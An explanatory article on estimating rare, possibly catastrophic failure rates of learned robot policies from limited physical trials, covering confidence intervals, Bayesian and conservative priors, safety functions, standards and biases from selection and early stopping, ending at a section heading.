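# Estimating rare failure rates of robot policies from limited physical trials

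## What a robot trial measures and why trials are few

A robot policy is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements. Engineers used to write these programs by hand but now often train them on recorded examples. A trained policy comes with no written list of the situations it can handle, so engineers measure its reliability by running the robot and counting failures. They usually run a few dozen trials, but failures that injure people or destroy property may happen only once in thousands or millions of attempts. Estimating the rate of such failures from so few trials involves both probability theory and experimental practice.

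A seller tests a robot arm by having it move objects from one bin to another, and it succeeds in all 20 trials. The buyer would like to conclude that the arm will work in the buyer's own warehouse and that people can safely stand next to it. Even for ordinary performance, *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), puts the highest failure rate compatible with 20 successes in 20 trials at about 14%, at 95% confidence. The test gives almost no information about the safety of bystanders, as much because of what each trial measures as because of how few trials the seller ran.

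### What happens in a trial

Many learned policies are neural networks trained to imitate people. A person steers the robot through the task dozens or hundreds of times, and training adjusts the network until its outputs resemble the recorded movements. A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the towel", and outputs movement commands. Its developers start from a model trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on robot data.

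*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reports a test much like the buyer's. A single arm with a two-fingered gripper and two cameras moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. A scheduler picked one of four policies at random, and the operator did not know which. The operator could step in only by triggering a safety stop. Each run had a limit of 30 seconds per item, and at the end the operator recorded how many items had reached the second bin, how many lay outside both bins and how the run had ended.

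A trial, also called a rollout or an episode, is one attempt at a task from a set starting scene, with a score at the end. A reset puts the scene back into a starting state before the next trial. The evaluator is the person or automatic system that sets up, watches and scores the trials. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) notes that even in carefully standardised benchmarks a person usually arranges the scene before every trial, and that rigorous protocols rely on human raters for the result. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of seven policies on low-cost arms, an operator reset each scene, varied the objects' positions within a set range, and marked the outcome as successful, suboptimal or failed. Evaluators do not always agree on such marks. The meaning of a score also depends on the trial rules. Gao and colleagues point out that 90% success with retries is a different result from 90% success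 at the first attempt.

The same policy can succeed in one trial and fail in the next because an object lies a centimetre further left or slips as the fingers close. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) names physical contact as a source of randomness that no evaluator can remove. Many policies also produce each movement by refining random numbers step by step, so identical images can lead to different movements. Small errors then accumulate because every movement changes the scene from which the policy computes the next one.

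### The operating distribution

Since results vary, the quantity to estimate is a probability. Snyder and colleagues define a policy's success rate as its average result when the starting scene comes at random from a fixed distribution. For a list of possible scenes this is

p = Σ w(s) × p(s),

where w(s) is the frequency of starting scene s and p(s) is the probability that the policy succeeds from it. The failure rate per trial is 1 − p. The frequencies that matter to a buyer are those of the operating distribution, the mix of scenes, objects and events that the robot will meet in use. A test has a mix of its own, and nothing guarantees that the two agree.

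Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, had a pair of robot arms fold a shirt from five starting arrangements, five times each. One policy succeeded in 18 of the 25 trials, or 72%. It succeeded every time from three of the arrangements, but in only 3 of 10 trials from the other two. The 72% figure applies when all five arrangements are equally common. If the observed fractions are the true success rates, the same policy would succeed 93% of the time (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3) in a laundry where the two hard arrangements make up a tenth of the work, and 30% of the time in one where every shirt arrives in one of those two arrangements.

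A policy's success rate can depend on details of the starting scene that a person would overlook. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran the shirt policy again from four of the same arrangements after the laboratory was reorganised. It failed in all 8 trials, although it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 from those arrangements. Arkhangelskiy found that one policy completed 58% of its work when the external camera and the receiving bin were on the same side of the workspace, and 36% when they were on opposite sides. The state in which the previous attempt left the robot can also matter. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) trained a small hobby arm to put a cube in a tray. It succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when a person placed the cube by hand, but in 28 of 47 when the robot ran continuously and a second policy returned the cube each time.

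Changing the mix of tasks has a similar effect. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on a fixed suite of 20 tasks and then on a stream of tasks that software generated from the objects on the table. The best policy fully completed 32% of its trials in the fixed suite and 13% in the stream. People scored the suite and software scored the stream, but the software tended to score too high, so the difference in scoring cannot explain the drop.

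When failures are rare, the choice of scenes can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose a worker's hand reaches into the bin once in 10,000 attempts, and the robot always strikes it. This scene alone adds one injury per 10,000 attempts to the failure rate in use. If nobody reaches into the bin during testing, even a million trials would not produce this injury.

### What a trial costs

Snyder and colleagues say that researchers usually run about 10 to 60 trials per setting, meaning one policy on one task under one set of conditions. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 well-known papers on robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials was most common. Even a large dataset can have few trials per setting. *ArmnetBench v0.1* contains 2,518 trials, but it spreads them over seven policies and twelve tasks, which leaves about 30 for each policy on each task.

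Trials are few mainly because they take so much human labour. With one operator at each robot, Sandhu and colleagues achieved 14.8 trials an hour, and every 100 trials took four hours of active human work. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports a faster rate, 180 trials in 202 minutes including resets, and *ArmnetBench v0.1* retrospectively estimates about 10 seconds of active operator time per trial, with one person supervising three robots. *R2S-Eval* (2026) found that operator time grows roughly in proportion to the number of trials, so larger runs save little labour per trial. At 14.8 trials an hour, 10,000 trials would occupy one robot for about 17 forty-hour weeks. A million would take nearly eight years of continuous running, or more than two at *RoboDojo*'s rate.

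Trials also take a long time because the policies are slow. Large networks need time to compute each movement, and the best policy in Arkhangelskiy's test took about seven times as long per item as a person steering the same arm. Failed attempts can take even longer, because a robot that hovers over an object without grasping it runs until the time limit. In Telrandhe and Sharma's first session, 5 of 11 attempts failed, and those five took 56% of the execution time.

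Robots and the objects they handle also wear out during testing. Telrandhe and Sharma had to re-seat the arm's wrist after two of their five sessions. During the trials for *ArmnetBench v0.1*, a carton and some velcro fasteners deteriorated, which may have changed the difficulty of the tasks. This limits how much can be learned by running more trials, because a long enough series no longer tests quite the same robot on the same objects.

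### Ordinary, hard and catastrophic failures

A success rate does not distinguish between failures that matter very differently to a buyer, so it helps to separate them by severity. An ordinary failure, such as a missed grasp or a timeout, leaves the task unfinished, but the policy could try again. A hard failure, such as throwing the object off the table, leaves the robot unable to recover without help. A catastrophic failure injures someone or does serious, lasting damage.

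Most recorded failures are ordinary. In Arkhangelskiy's test, most runs that fell short ran out of time, and the four policies lost between 3.5% and 5.7% of items outside the workspace. Safety stops are harder to classify, because they are interventions (human actions needed to keep the robot working) that end an event before anyone can see how severe it would have been.

Severe failures don't necessarily become more or less common when ordinary failures do. For example, a hypothetical policy A might move fast and close its gripper firmly, while policy B moves slowly and stops whenever its force sensor registers something unexpected. Policy B would often leave the job unfinished as a result.

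| Result per million attempts | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 980,000 | 920,000 |
| Ordinary failure | 19,000 | 78,000 |
| Hard failure without injury | 900 | 1,999 |
| Injury | 100 | 1 |

Policy A succeeds more often than policy B but injures people 100 times as often. A buyer who runs 20 trials of each will probably choose A, because it has a 67% chance of succeeding in every trial, compared with 19% for B, and only a 0.2% chance of injuring anyone during the test.

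The same pattern may appear in real data. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies at flipping and serving a pancake. One succeeded in 11 of 17 trials and collided with something in two of them, while another succeeded in 4 of 23 and never collided. In Arkhangelskiy's test, the vision-language-action policy π0.5 completed more of its work than ACT, a smaller policy, but the operator stopped it for safety in about 4% of runs, compared with at most 2% for ACT. These differences are based on few events and could be due to chance.

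A dangerous event may also not affect a trial's score. In an example evaluation by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a trial counted as a success if an energy bar ended up on a tray and the tray on the table, and collisions with other items did not count as failures. Under such a rule, a trial in which the arm hit a bystander and then completed the task would count as a success.

### Failures per attempt and failures per hour

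A failure rate needs a unit. Laboratories count failures per trial, factories tend to think in hours, and road safety statistics use miles. Converting between them requires the pace of work:

failures per hour = failures per attempt × attempts per hour.

*Pickalo* (2026), an industrial bin-picking system, removed about 600 objects an hour with a success rate of 97%. That implies roughly 619 attempts an hour (600 ÷ 0.97), of which 19 fail, or about one every three minutes. At the same pace, policy A from the table would injure someone every 16 hours of operation. Policy B would injure someone about every 1,600 hours, or 67 days of continuous operation. A warehouse with 100 robots running policy B would have one injury every 16 hours.

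The choice of unit can change a comparison. If two robots fail equally often per attempt but one works at half the speed, the slower one has half as many failures per hour. That helps a person who stands beside it all day, but a company with a fixed number of objects to move can expect the same number of failures from either robot. For vehicles, average speed converts miles to hours, so one crash per million miles at 20 miles an hour is one crash per 50,000 hours. In any unit, a claim about rare failures means little without the exposure, which is the number of trials, hours or miles over which failures were counted.

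### Independence

Nearly all statistical methods for failure rates assume that trials are independent, like coin tosses. This means that if the failure rate is already known, knowing the result of one trial doesn't help predict the result of another. Robot trials often violate this assumption because they share a room, a camera position, an operator and sometimes the same pile of objects.

In bin picking, for example, if the gripper misses an awkwardly placed object and leaves it where it was, the next attempt starts from almost the same scene and may well fail in the same way. Such repeated failures are common enough that *Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking* (2020) defines a measure for them, the number of failed picks directly followed by another failed pick, per object picked. The scene also changes during a run. *Pickalo*'s results worsened in the last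 ten minutes of each half-hour run, when the remaining objects tended to lie near the edges of the bin, where its gripper could hardly reach.

Failures do not always cluster, and researchers can check whether they do. In Telrandhe and Sharma's cube-placing task, 62% of attempts made right after a failure succeeded, compared with 60% of all attempts. This gives no sign of clustering, but only 13 attempts came right after a failure, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

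When trials depend on one another, the raw count overstates the evidence. A run in Arkhangelskiy's test contained about 4.4 placements on average, all from the same initial heap and under the same camera view, and the placement times within a run were strongly correlated. In the model Arkhangelskiy fitted to plan sample sizes, those 4.4 placements carry about as much information as two independent ones. The buyer should therefore ask how the seller obtained the 20 successes. If the arm moved 20 objects out of one bin on one afternoon, the test had only one chance to include a condition that arises on one day in a hundred, such as low sun shining into the camera.

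## What a small number of trials can show about a failure rate

The buyer who has seen 20 successes in 20 trials needs to know which failure rates could plausibly have produced that result. Assume for now that the trials are independent and that their starting scenes come at random from the operating distribution. If the policy fails with probability q in each trial, the chance of exactly k failures in n trials is

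P(k failures) = C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose the k failed trials out of n. Statisticians call this the binomial model. It puts the chance of 20 straight successes at 0.95^20, or 36%, for a policy that fails 5% of the time, and at 12% for one that fails 10% of the time. A clean test is therefore quite an ordinary result for a policy that drops every twentieth object.

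### Intervals for a success rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook version, the normal or Wald interval, starts from the observed success rate p̂ and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula estimates the standard error from p̂ itself. When every trial succeeds, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, even after only ten trials. Likewise, it shrinks to 0% when every trial fails. Such results are common in robot testing. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20 trials in a test, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true rate in at least 36% of such tests.

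The Wilson interval computes the standard error from each candidate rate p, and keeps every p for which the observed p̂ lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two ends, with z = 1.96, gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If a policy succeeds in all n trials, the lower end of the Wilson interval for its success rate is n/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ten trials, this is 72%. *VoLo* (2026), a robot manipulation paper with 42 physical trials per system, reports Wilson intervals because the normal-approximation interval is unreliable for small success counts. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for testing AI agents that operate computers.

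The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial model. Its lower end is the success rate at which the chance of doing at least as well as observed is 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which the chance of doing no better than observed is 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is and however many trials are run. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it for that reason to bound the failure probability of learned policies in simulation.

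| Successes | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval | One-sided upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42–98% | 40–89% | 35–93% | 60.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% | 69–100% | 25.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 83–100% | 13.9% |
| 50 of 50 | 100–100% | 93–100% | 93–100% | 5.8% |

The first three ranges are for the success rate and allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The last column is a Clopper–Pearson bound that puts the whole 5% on one side, which suits a buyer who only wants to know how high the failure rate could be.

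Wilson intervals can fall well short of their stated 95% coverage when failures are rare. If a policy fails slightly less than 0.9% of the time, a single failure in 20 trials produces an interval that excludes the true rate, and coverage drops to about 84%. This error is safe for the buyer because it makes the policy look worse than it is, but Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for anyone who needs the stated 95%.

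### Trials without a failure

The bound in the last column has a simple form when no trial fails. A policy with failure rate q gets through n trials with probability (1 − q)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small q, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. This "rule of three" gives 15% for 20 trials and 6% for 50, compared with exact bounds of 13.9% and 5.8%. For 1,000 trials, both methods give 0.3%.

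The bound means that a policy with a failure rate of 13.9% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all 20 trials. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 13.9%. The formula can also be applied to one kind of failure at a time. If a robot misses five grasps in 50 trials but injures nobody, the bound on its injury rate is 5.8%.

Turning the formula round gives the number of clean trials needed for a claim, n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q), or about 3/q.

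| Claimed failure rate, at most | Clean trials needed | Robot time at three minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 17 years |

These times assume that the robot runs day and night. They also assume that no trial fails, which is likely only if the policy's true failure rate is well below the claimed one. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, the policy has only a 5% chance of completing the 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than that. If one trial fails, supporting the same claim takes about 4.7 million trials in total.

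A dangerous policy can pass a shorter test. Policy A in the earlier example injures someone once in 10,000 attempts, and it would get through 3,000 trials without an injury 74% of the time.

### Bounding the whole distribution of scores

Many evaluators give graded scores, such as the share of ice cubes that reached the sink. Two policies can have the same average score even if one of them occasionally fails badly. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applies an existing bound on the whole distribution of scores to learned robot policies. For every score x, the method adds a constant ε to the share of trials that scored x or lower. With 95% confidence, the resulting curve lies on or above the true curve at every x at once, so the same trials yield bounds on the average, the median and the worst tenth of results. The constant depends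 only on the number of trials, n, and the confidence level. At 95% confidence, a slightly loose formula is ε = √(ln(20)/(2n)), which gives about 0.17 for 50 trials.

To check the method on each of five tasks, Vincent and colleagues computed 100 bounds, each from 40 simulated trials, and compared them with results from 1,000 trials. The distribution bounds held in 91% to 97% of cases, close to the intended 95%. The raw distributions from the same small samples were too optimistic about half the time.

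For rare disasters, the distribution bound is weaker than a bound from a simple count. The constant ε applies even to the worst scores, so 50 trials without an injury give an upper bound of 17% on the injury rate, compared with 5.8% from counting injuries. The relative gap widens with more testing, because ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n while the counting bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. After 1,000 trials without an injury, the two bounds are 3.9% and 0.3%. The distribution bound is more useful for estimating how often a policy performs at a mediocre level.

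For pass-or-fail results, Vincent and colleagues use a bound that is tighter on average than Clopper–Pearson. It adds a random number U between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which removes the slack caused by counting in whole numbers. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − (0.05/(1 − U))^(1/20). This is 13.9% if U is 0, 10.9% if U is 0.5, and zero if U is above 0.95. The method is correct over many repetitions, but it is a poor choice for safety claims because one in twenty tests with no failures would give an upper bound of zero.

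Some later papers bound narrower quantities. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) returns to bounding average performance and uses simulated trials to narrow the interval. *CORE-RL* bounds only the probability of failure.

### How much the prior matters

Bayesian statistics gives the probability that the failure rate is below some value, which is what the buyer wanted to know. But the buyer must first state a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b act roughly like counts of earlier failures and successes. After k failures in n trials, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with an average failure rate of (a + k)/(a + b + n).

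The table shows upper bounds on the failure rate after tests with no failures, using three different priors. Under each prior, the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound shown. The uniform prior treats all failure rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The third prior expresses a belief that the policy fails about once in 1,000 trials.

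| Prior | Before testing | After 20 clean trials | After 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 13.3% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 99.4% | 9.0% | 0.19% |
| Confident, Beta(1, 999) | 0.30% | 0.29% | 0.15% |

With the confident prior, 20 trials move the result only from 0.30% to 0.29%, so nearly all of the apparent evidence comes from the prior. Even the two supposedly neutral priors give results that differ by about a third after 20 trials, and still do after 1,000, because trials without failures cannot show how close to zero the rate is.

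Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system operate continuously for some time without failure should give it a 50% chance of running that long again. Nearly the same rule applies to robot trials. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next m trials all succeed after n successes and no failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 20 successes in 20 trials, the next 20 have a 51% chance of all succeeding.

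### Assuming the worst defensible prior

The choice of prior matters more because assessors can rarely justify it in detail. An engineer may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that this robot meets its design goal" but not a complete probability distribution over failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statement the engineer can defend and, among all the priors consistent with it, finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

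Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. Let ε now be the design goal, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p the larger failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n trials without failure, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at the design goal and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. The doubt sits there because a much worse system would probably have failed during the test, whereas one just above p is the hardest to detect. The assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most p is then at least

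θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the buyer wants 95% confidence that a robot injures someone in at most one trial in 1,000, and the design goal is one in 100,000. With 90% prior confidence that the design meets that goal, the formula requires about 755 injury-free trials, compared with 2,995 without a prior. With 10% prior confidence, it requires about 5,200. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Strong prior confidence cut the fatality-free distance needed to show that they were as safe as human drivers from 275 million to 69 million miles, while weak confidence raised it to 476 million.

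The reduction in required trials disappears quickly when failures occur. With failures in the data, the worst prior puts the probability θ at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers physically possible, because a system that good would hardly ever fail. If that rate is one in a billion, a single injury raises the requirement in the example from 755 trials to about 14,600. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, similarly found that each additional failure requires much more testing.

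No number of failure-free trials can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor never offered any reason to believe a stricter one. An assessor who reuses a prior that was conservative for one claim can also end up too optimistic about another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for the chance that the next m uses will all succeed, and it differs from the one above.

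Using this approach is more honest than choosing a Beta prior freely, but the prior confidence θ still has to be justified. To support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, with a design goal 100 times stricter, even 90% prior confidence leaves about 755,000 trials to complete without a failure. That would take more than four years of continuous running, so most of the assurance has to come from whatever justified the 90%.

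### The 1993 argument against testing alone

Software engineers faced this problem earlier, when regulators wanted some aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing could not show that a system was this reliable.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a single failure would not give a precise estimate of the rate.

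Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. At the 40th failure of one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. At the 130th, it was 70 times.

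Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and do so independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But no feasible test can establish that the failures are independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program received a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

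Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence from outside the test could close the gap. To believe in a median time to failure of a million hours after testing a system for 1,000 hours, an observer essentially has to believe it beforehand. A good development method helps only a little, because the record of any method is short. If a method has succeeded in all five attempts, and nobody has other reasons to trust it, the chance of success on the sixth is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings rather than to the real thing.

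These arguments don't depend on how the software works, so they also apply to learned policies. If anything, learned policies are harder to vouch for because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, most established methods of gaining assurance can't be used with machine learning. Assurance must therefore rely more on operational testing.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the common reading of the argument, that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000. The failure probability an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt became whether the simulation and the automatic scoring were trustworthy.

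### Moving part of the claim out of the policy

If nobody can show that the policy is safe enough, engineers can build the robot so that safety does not depend entirely on the policy. Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems. Under British nuclear guidelines they cite, no safety case could assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed additional, separate protection.

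A robot might have a separate safety function that stops the arm when someone crosses a light curtain. Suppose that 299 clean trials show, at 95% confidence, that the policy makes a dangerous movement in at most 1% of trials. If the safety function misses no more than one in 10,000 of those movements, then a dangerous movement goes unstopped in at most one in a million trials. The 299 trials take 15 hours, whereas testing the policy alone to the same bound would take 17 years. The light curtain is also much easier to verify than a neural network, because it does one simple thing and engineers can inspect how it works.

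The multiplication is valid only if the safety function is no more likely to fail when the policy misbehaves. If a collision detector uses the same camera as the policy, sunlight may blind both, and they will then fail together, much like the 27 programs. A light curtain with its own sensors and wiring is more likely to be independent, though it may still share a power supply with the rest of the system.

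Limits on force and speed help protect people even when the robot fails to notice them. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms carries 5 joules at one metre per second but only about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. If the motors cannot exceed the speed limit, it caps the energy of every movement the policy could request, including in scenes nobody tested. Engineers can calculate this cap from the arm's mechanics without estimating how often the policy errs.

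These measures protect only against the hazards that engineers foresaw. A slow, weak arm can still pour boiling water on someone or hold out a knife blade-first. A light curtain does not protect anyone from a battery that the robot has crushed and left smouldering in the bin. Such harms depend on what the robot does with objects, so the safety claim still rests partly on the policy's failure rate.

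Records of the safety function's failures also need to distinguish between types of error. A monitor that checks a policy's commands can miss a dangerous command or block a harmless one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if a log records only that an error occurred, the safety estimate can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to interpret the log cautiously.

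### Hourly targets for safety functions

Two international standards set numerical targets for such functions. ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls and ranks them by performance level (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that operate continuously or often, both express the target as the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The last column applies the rule of three to the less strict end of each range.

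| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508 | Failure-free running needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | none | 3.4 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b | SIL 1 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 | 3,420 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | SIL 4 | 34,200 years |

Manufacturers show that a stop circuit meets PL d by calculating its failure rate rather than running it for 342 years. The calculation uses the failure rates of components, the use of duplicate channels and the share of faults that the circuit detects by itself. This works for parts that wear out or break at random. For design errors in software, the standards mostly prescribe careful development practices. IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*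 notes, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the standard's users still did not agree on what following its practices implies about a finished system's failure rate.

The targets apply to the safety function, not to the learned policy. A "PL d" rating on a data sheet may mean that the circuit for stopping the arm fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. The rating does not measure how often the policy will swing the arm at someone, or cover harms that stopping the arm does not prevent. Policy B in the earlier example injures someone about once in 1,600 hours at an industrial pace, or 6 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is six times the loosest limit in the table. A robot running policy B could still carry a PL d label for its stopping circuit.

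### What invalidates a bound

All of these calculations concern one fixed policy under one fixed set of conditions. The guarantee in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), which bounds a learned controller's average performance, requires developers to fix the policy before they draw the test scenes, and to draw the scenes independently of training and model selection. Deciding when to stop testing based on the results also invalidates an ordinary bound, although special sequential tests allow it. Correlated trials and scoring mistakes cause other problems.

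Changing the policy is the most common way to invalidate a bound on its failure rate. A developer who sees a failure in trial 40 will want to retrain on similar scenes, and the new policy may well be better. But retraining can change the network's behaviour everywhere, including in scenes it used to handle, so without further assumptions the 39 earlier successes can't count toward a bound for the new policy.

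Conservative Bayesian inference can carry over some of the old evidence if the developer can justify believing that the new version is no worse. In the example with 755 clean trials of the old version, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 200 further clean trials if the developer is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. If the developer is only 80% sure, it requires about 1,900, more than the old version needed. The requirement is higher because the 90% confidence in the original design does not transfer to the new version, and a 20% chance that the update made things worse outweighs the old test results. The assessor would do better to establish confidence in the new design directly.

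Changed conditions can be just as damaging to an estimate. The shirt-folding policy that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested originally succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, which gives a lower bound of about 44% on its success rate. After the laboratory was reorganised, the policy failed eight times in a row. That would have had a probability below 1% if the bound had still held, so a bound that was reasonable for the old laboratory was useless for the new one.

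People are not good at predicting which changes matter. Vincent and colleagues recoloured objects or walls in their five simulated tasks. Performance fell badly in two tasks, one with a can and one with a square part, but changed little in the others, including one where the cube to be lifted was changed to blue. They also tested a real robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials with other objects on the table and in 4 of 50 when one of those objects was red. These results give valid lower bounds on its success rate of 64% for the first setup and 3.5% for the second.

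Choosing the version with the best score is enough to bias its measured success rate upward. Suppose a developer trains ten versions that all succeed exactly 80% of the time, and gives each of them 20 trials. The best score among the ten will be about 93% on average, purely through luck. The same bias affects tests that require zero failures. A version that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing 20 trials without a failure, but with ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 73%.

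A seller who tests ten versions and presents only the one that succeeded in all 20 of its trials is overstating the evidence. If all ten versions have a true failure rate of 13.9%, the chance that at least one succeeds in all 20 trials is 40%, not the 5% on which the bound relies. Dividing the allowed 5% error among the ten versions corrects for this and raises the bound for the chosen version to 23%. Alternatively, the seller can use the first round only to choose a version and then run 20 new trials on it. If those all succeed, the 13.9% bound is valid. The buyer should therefore ask how many versions the seller tested and whether the 20 successes came before or after the choice.

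## Tests that can be stopped early

A seller with only one version of a policy can still get a misleading result by choosing when to stop testing. A policy that fails in 10% of trials takes about 72 trials on average to succeed 20 times in a row. If the seller stops there and reports only the last 20, the buyer learns nothing, because any policy that can do the task at all would eventually pass.

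Researchers who compare two policies often make a milder version of this mistake. They run 10 trials of each, see a promising but inconclusive difference, and run 10 more. Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results after every trial and stop early when the answer is clear, without raising the false positive rate above its stated level.

### Repeated looks at the same data

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good policies if the evaluator fixes the number of trials beforehand and tests once. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how this chance changes when researchers repeat the test as results come in and stop at the first significant result.

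| Looks at the data | False positive rate if each look uses the 5% level | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The false positive rate is 37% with 100 looks at the data and 100% with unlimited looks. These figures assume normally distributed measurements, but other kinds of data give similar results. The problem also occurs at sample sizes typical of robot testing. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations with a first look after 10 observations and four more at intervals of 10, which produced false positives up to 14.3% of the time.

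Five separate experiments, each tested at the 5% level, would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. Five looks at one experiment do so less often because each look reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. The false positive rate still rises with each additional look. When two policies are equally good, the difference between their success counts changes at random as trials accumulate, and that difference, measured in standard errors, eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

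A simple remedy is to plan the number of looks and use a stricter significance level at each, as shown in the last column of the table. Pocock applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned looks. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 34% of patients on one combination and 53% on the other. That difference was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1.6% level that five looks require, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive.

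### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

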